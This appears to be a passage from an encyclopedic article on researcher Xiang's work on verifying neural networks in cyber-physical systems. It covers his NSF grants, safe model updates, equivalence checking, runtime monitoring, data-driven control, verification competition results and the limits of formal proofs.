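In 2022 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Xiang a $498,985 CAREER award, a grant that supports research and teaching by early-career faculty. He was the first person at Augusta University to win one. Schwarzmann said that fewer than one in five proposals succeed. CPS-VO's *CAREER*, a page on a website for cyber-physical systems researchers, lists the grant as award 2143351, running from June 2022 to May 2027.

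The project is about software updates. A safety proof for a neural network applies to one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so an update meant to improve a car's driving can void the proof that the car was safe. The traditional remedy is to verify each new version before installing it. Augusta University's *CAREER*, which carries the project's abstract, explains that this does not work for components that learn during operation. Such a network may have changed by the time a proof is finished.

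Xiang proposed work on three remedies:

- Incremental verification would build on earlier results, so that engineers would not have to verify every version from scratch.
- Self-adapting monitors would keep checking a system as its learned components change.
- Safe upgrade procedures would take safety into account during the upgrade itself. One part of this is to design a safety backup together with the upgrade.

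His earlier methods offer a starting point for the first two. The merged network can compare an old version with a new one as it compares a large network with a small one. If a proof shows that the old version's output never exceeds 4.2 and the limit is 5, any update that changes the output by less than 0.8 is safe too. For a monitor whose network uses only measured values, an update would require new auxiliary networks, but these are quick to build from the new weights, and the gains could stay the same.

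The plan included an indoor testbed of camera-guided autonomous vehicles with upgradable neural networks. It also included new courses, hands-on training for students and science camp activities for schoolchildren. In *CAREER*, a poster on the project, Xiang (2025) divided the research into safe upgraded models, safe upgrade procedures and applications to autonomous vehicles and similar systems.

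A second NSF grant, of $499,000, began in September 2022. Xiang led this three-year project with Jason Orlosky on systems that people and machines control together, such as a drone with a remote human pilot. They planned to model human behaviour from data and to use extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality, to help people control the machines.

### Public statements on machine learning safety

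Xiang explained his reasons for this work in a 2022 interview with Augusta University. He said that using machine learning in safety-critical systems could cause "some safety issues", so engineers should verify a new version before uploading it. He called this "a very critical procedure during the lifetime of the cyber-physical system". He said that self-driving cars and drones that use machine learning will need upgrades, and that his results "may be helpful" in keeping them safe.

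His long-term goal is for cyber-physical systems to adapt by themselves and remain trustworthy for as long as they are in use, including in "open environments" outside the laboratory. He described the CAREER project as a critical step towards that goal.

In the 2021 monitoring paper, Xiang wrote that because neural networks are vulnerable, systems containing them were restricted to uses with the lowest safety requirements. On his *Projects* page, he says that people mostly treat neural networks as "black boxes with no assurance in safety" because they lack efficient ways to analyse the networks. He also argues there that traditional ways of handling disturbances, such as robust control, are no longer valid when an attacker can design the disturbance. This is too broad, because some robust control methods guarantee safety against every disturbance up to a given size, whether random or deliberate.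 His own interval observer likewise allows for any outside input within a stated range.

These comments are all about accidents and attacks involving particular physical systems. In the interview and on his project pages, Xiang does not mention catastrophic risk from AI, the alignment of general-purpose models or AI regulation.

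## Research since 2023 and its place in the field

Since 2023 Xiang has worked mainly on compressed networks, models learned from data, safety checks during operation, and control without a model. His frequent co-authors Zihao Mo, Yejiang Yang and Shuaizheng Lu were at Augusta with him in 2024, and another, Tao Wang, is at Southwest Jiaotong University.

### Compressed and updated networks

Xiang's 2022 work with Shao measured how far a small network could differ from the large one it replaced. In *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (2024), Mo, Yang and colleagues used a measurement of this kind to repair a compressed network when the difference is too large. In another 2024 paper, Chen, Mo and colleagues studied knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one's outputs. They worked out how the training loss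 relates to the approximate bisimulation error, the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, and used that relationship to reduce the error.

The group's most recent tool for comparing networks is EqBaB (2025), short for "Efficient Equivalence Verification for Compressed DNNs with Bound Propagation". Xiang's 2025 project poster lists it as a result of the CAREER grant, along with MaxDNet, a framework for verifying compressed networks and restoring their performance. "BaB" usually stands for branch and bound, which the leading verification tools combine with bound propagation.

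Bound propagation carries limits on the neurons' values from layer to layer. It works badly for comparing two networks when applied to each separately. If two identical networks both have outputs between 2 and 3, subtracting one range from the other gives a difference between −1 and 1, although the true difference is always zero. According to *ReluDiff* (2020), leading tools still struggled to prove that two identical networks were the same. *ReluDiff* instead bounded the difference between corresponding neurons.

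For example, suppose compression rounds a weight from 2 to 1.9, and the input lies between 0 and 1. Computed separately, the two outputs range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1.9, which would allow a difference anywhere from −1.9 to 2. But both outputs use the same input, so the difference is exactly 0.1 times that input and lies between 0 and 0.1. Linear bound propagation can also keep this relationship, because it expresses each limit as a function of the input.

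The ReLU function makes these limits looser because it bends at zero. If a neuron's weighted sum *x* lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight line above the function is (*x* + 1)/2. At *x* = 0 this line allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. This slack can cause a false alarm, an apparent violation that no real input produces. Branch and bound then splits the problem into smaller ones, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains. One way is to treat *x* ≤ 0 and *x* ≥ 0 as separate cases. The function is a straight line in each, so the neuron's slack disappears. Xiang's 2018 algorithm also split only where necessary, but it divided the inputs rather than the neurons. Every split adds another case to check, so both methods can still run out of time.

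Teuber, Kern, Janzen and colleagues (2025) distinguish ε-equivalence, where two networks' outputs differ by at most ε, from top-1 equivalence, where the networks always choose the same class. Xiang's approximate bisimulation is a form of ε-equivalence, which suits controllers because the size of an action matters. It can be misleading for classifiers. If one network scores two classes 0.51 and 0.49 and another scores them 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the networks choose different classes.

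Teuber and colleagues list verification after retraining as one use of equivalence proofs, so the same tools could support the CAREER project's goal of safe updates. However, a network equivalent to a faulty one has the same faults, and the comparison is inconclusive if an update changes the outputs too much.

Other researchers reuse parts of the old proof instead. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, translate the original and compressed networks into logical formulas. They use minimal unsatisfiable cores, small sets of constraints that cannot all hold at once, to guide verification of the compressed network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also reuses contradictions found in earlier searches, and cites the NNV paper that Xiang co-wrote. Reusing a proof can help even when the outputs have changed a lot, if enough of the old reasoning still applies.

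### Turning a learned model into a map

To verify a control loop, engineers need a model of the physical system. For some systems, such as a human operator, nobody has reliable equations, but a neural network can learn a model from data. Learning such models is one aim of Xiang's project with Jason Orlosky on human-machine systems. According to *Projects*, they want to capture both how people move and how they make decisions, with tests that include eye tracking, gaze control and remote drone piloting. Augusta University's research database lists the project's end date as 31 August 2026, a year after its original three-year term was due to end.

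A learned model may predict well and still be hard to analyse. Yang, Wang and Xiang (2025), in *Neural transition system abstraction for neural network dynamical system models*, reduce such a model to a transition system, a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. One generally builds such a system by dividing the state space into cells and computing the set of states reachable from each. The system includes a move from one cell to another if the set reachable from the first overlaps the second.

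As a made-up example, a model predicts the gap between two cars, in metres, one time step ahead. The cells are "far" (over 60), "middle" (30 to 60), "close" (10 to 30) and "danger" (below 10).

| Starting cell | Computed gap after one step | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 50–90 | Far, middle |
| Middle | 25–70 | Far, middle, close |
| Close | 15–45 | Middle, close |

Yang and colleagues check properties written in computation tree logic, a branching-time logic that can express what happens on every possible future path and on at least one. In the example, "on every path, the gap never becomes dangerous" is true from the first three cells, because none of their arrows leads to "danger". "Wherever the system goes, it can still get back to far" is also true on the map, because the system can return through "middle".

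Only the first result is certain to hold for the neural model. An over-approximation can add arrows but never removes any, so if no path on the map leads to danger, no path in the model does. But an arrow shows only that some point in a cell might make that move. If the true gap after a step from "close" were always between 15 and 28, the arrow to "middle" would be false and the cars would never get far apart again. Smaller cells reduce this problem, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables, as it did in Xiang's 2017 method.

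Xiang has also returned to hybrid systems. *Publications* lists several papers from 2023 to 2025 on neural hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with the separate modes found in Xiang's early work. One, by Yang, Mo and Xiang, combines hybrid learning with transition maps.

### Estimating risk during operation

Xiang's 2021 monitor was designed for exact measurements. A car that uses a neural network to judge distances from camera images has only estimates, and their errors may have no useful upper limit. Brown, Nguyen, Xiang, Wolf and Tran (2025) address such systems in *Perception-based Quantitative Runtime Verification for Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their method is "quantitative" because it measures how likely a violation is, while an ordinary monitor gives only a yes-or-no verdict.

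Suppose a car must stay at least 10 metres from an obstacle and its perception network estimates the distance at 12 metres. If the estimate could be wrong by up to 6 metres, an ordinary monitor can show only that the car might be too close. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the probability that the car is too close is about 16 per cent. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, it is about 2 per cent. The car could brake hard when the probability is 16 per cent and gently when it is 2 per cent.

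The paper fits the aims of Xiang's NSF project with Hoang-Dung Tran, his former colleague in Johnson's group. They planned a formal language, probabilistic star temporal logic, for requirements that involve both time and uncertainty, such as a car keeping its distance for the next five seconds with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. A probabilistic star extends the star sets of their earlier work by adding a probability distribution over the points in the set. They planned to test the methods on F1Tenth, a platform of small autonomous cars with a matching simulator.

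The project began on 1 December 2023 and was due to end on 30 November 2026. According to the dates in the university's database, CAREER is the only one of Xiang's three NSF projects still running in December 2026.

### Control without a model

Xiang has also continued to publish in control theory. Lu and Xiang's 2025 article in *Automatica*, *Model-free stabilization for discrete-time large-scale systems with time-delays*, concerns systems made of many connected parts, where a change in one part may take time to affect another. Accurate equations for all the parts and connections are hard to find, so the controller has to be designed from recorded data.

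For example, suppose an unknown linear system has one state variable. In one trial, the state is 1, the control is 0 and the next state is 1.2, so the state grows without control. In a second trial, the state is 1, the control is 1 and the next state is 1.7. Because the system is linear, three times the first trial minus twice the second gives another possible trial, with a state of 1, a control of −2 and a next state of 0.2. So a controller that applies −2 times the state will shrink the state to a fifth of its value at every step. For larger systems, a computer can search for suitable combinations together with a Lyapunov function that proves stability.

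Control without a model still relies on assumptions. This example assumes that the system is linear and the measurements are accurate. If each recorded next state could be wrong by 0.05, the combined result could be wrong by 0.25, and the controller would still work. With errors of 0.2, the combined error could reach 1, and the data would no longer be enough to prove stability.

*Data-driven controller design of discrete-time switched systems using virtual clock approach* (Li, Wang and Xiang, 2025) applies data-driven design to switched systems, a subject of Xiang's early work. Augusta University's staff page lists another 2025 paper, on data-driven decentralised control, in which each part of a large system has its own controller.

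### What current tools can verify

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks. A tool settled a question by proving a property or finding an input that violates it. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 points, so the maximum total was 2,400.

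| Place | Tool | Score | Questions settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |

NNV, the tool Xiang helped develop at Vanderbilt, settled 59 per cent of the questions, while the winner settled 94 per cent. Xiang was not on the 2026 NNV team, which Johnson's group at Vanderbilt ran, or on the team for n2v, NNV's successor in Python. nnenum, which came eleventh, also uses star sets, and Vibecheck uses them as one of several techniques. Stanley Bak, a co-author of the original NNV paper, and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code.

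The best tools run linear bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors, while nearly all of NNV's methods run on ordinary processors. EqBaB's name suggests that it combines the same techniques, so Xiang's group has moved towards the leading approach. EqBaB was not in the competition, which mostly tests one network at a time. This focus may change because the competition's new standard format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that involve several networks. Previously, comparing two networks required merging them into one, as in Xiang and Shao's method.

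The largest network in the main track was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 questions covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The winner's total implies that it settled some questions in every benchmark, including this one. Most networks were much smaller. The two vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, had about 70,000 parameters each. The language benchmark used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. They read 30 numbers that a separate language model, which was not part of the proof, had computed from each sentence.

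The most common property is local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input alters the answer. In 2018 Xiang, Tran and Johnson proved this for changes to nine corner pixels. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to be easy to verify, which classified 85 per cent of test images correctly. The tool α,β-CROWN proved the network robust on 60 per cent of the test images when every colour value could change by up to 2/255. For 14 per cent of the images, it gave no result within 1,000 seconds. Other benchmarks covered aircraft collision avoidance, limits in power networks and the stability of controllers.

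Progress has been slower for closed loops, which are closer to Xiang's own interests. In the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on the same twelve loops as in 2025. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. One loop is an adaptive cruise control system whose controller has five layers of 20 neurons, the same size as the controller Xiang and Shao compressed in 2022. Another loop has a controller with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. These controllers are much smaller than VGG-16, but the tools have to track the physical system as well as the network.

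Xiang's methods are therefore no longer the fastest for checking a single network. His current work is more distinctive where it connects verification to control theory, through live monitors, learned hybrid models and comparisons of controller versions.

### When the model or the specification is wrong

The main objection to all this work is that a proof covers only the system as modelled and the requirement as written. Even a small modelling choice can affect the results. In the 2025 closed-loop comparison, most tools assumed that the controller updates its action at fixed intervals and holds it in between, while one tool, immrax, assumed continuous updates. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) attribute different results on two benchmarks to this difference.

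A similar gap exists inside the network, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that an output very close to a limit can therefore be safe in one implementation and unsafe in another. Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring a safety margin larger than the rounding error, or by using tools such as PyRAT that can account for rounding.

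Runtime monitoring can correct some errors in the model. A proof made in advance may assume that a car starts between 80 and 100 metres behind another, whereas a monitor can measure the actual distance. A system's parameters in operation may also differ from those assumed earlier, which *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, co-written by Xiang, gives as a reason for monitoring. But the monitor in that paper uses fixed parameters too. If worn brakes slow a car less than the model predicts, its true speed could rise above the monitor's upper bound. A speed sensor would reveal this error because its reading would fall outside the bounds, but an error in a variable that no sensor measures could go unnoticed.

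Quantitative assessment allows for uncertainty but needs a reliable estimate of it. In the obstacle example, a monitor that assumed a standard deviation of 1 metre when the true value was 2 would report a risk of 2 per cent instead of 16. Conformal prediction, NNV's newest method for large networks, has a related weakness. It sets its limits using example data, so its guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble those examples. Xiang and Tran's project is meant for unfamiliar environments, where engineers have the least data for estimating uncertainty.

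Both approaches can check only the requirements they are given. In the cruise control benchmark, the gap to the car in front must stay above 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds at the current speed, for five seconds after that car starts to brake. The requirement doesn't cover traffic behind, so a controller that always braked as hard as possible could pass. Even if another car were about to hit the braking car from behind, a monitor checking the same requirement would raise no alarm, and a quantitative check would show a low risk.
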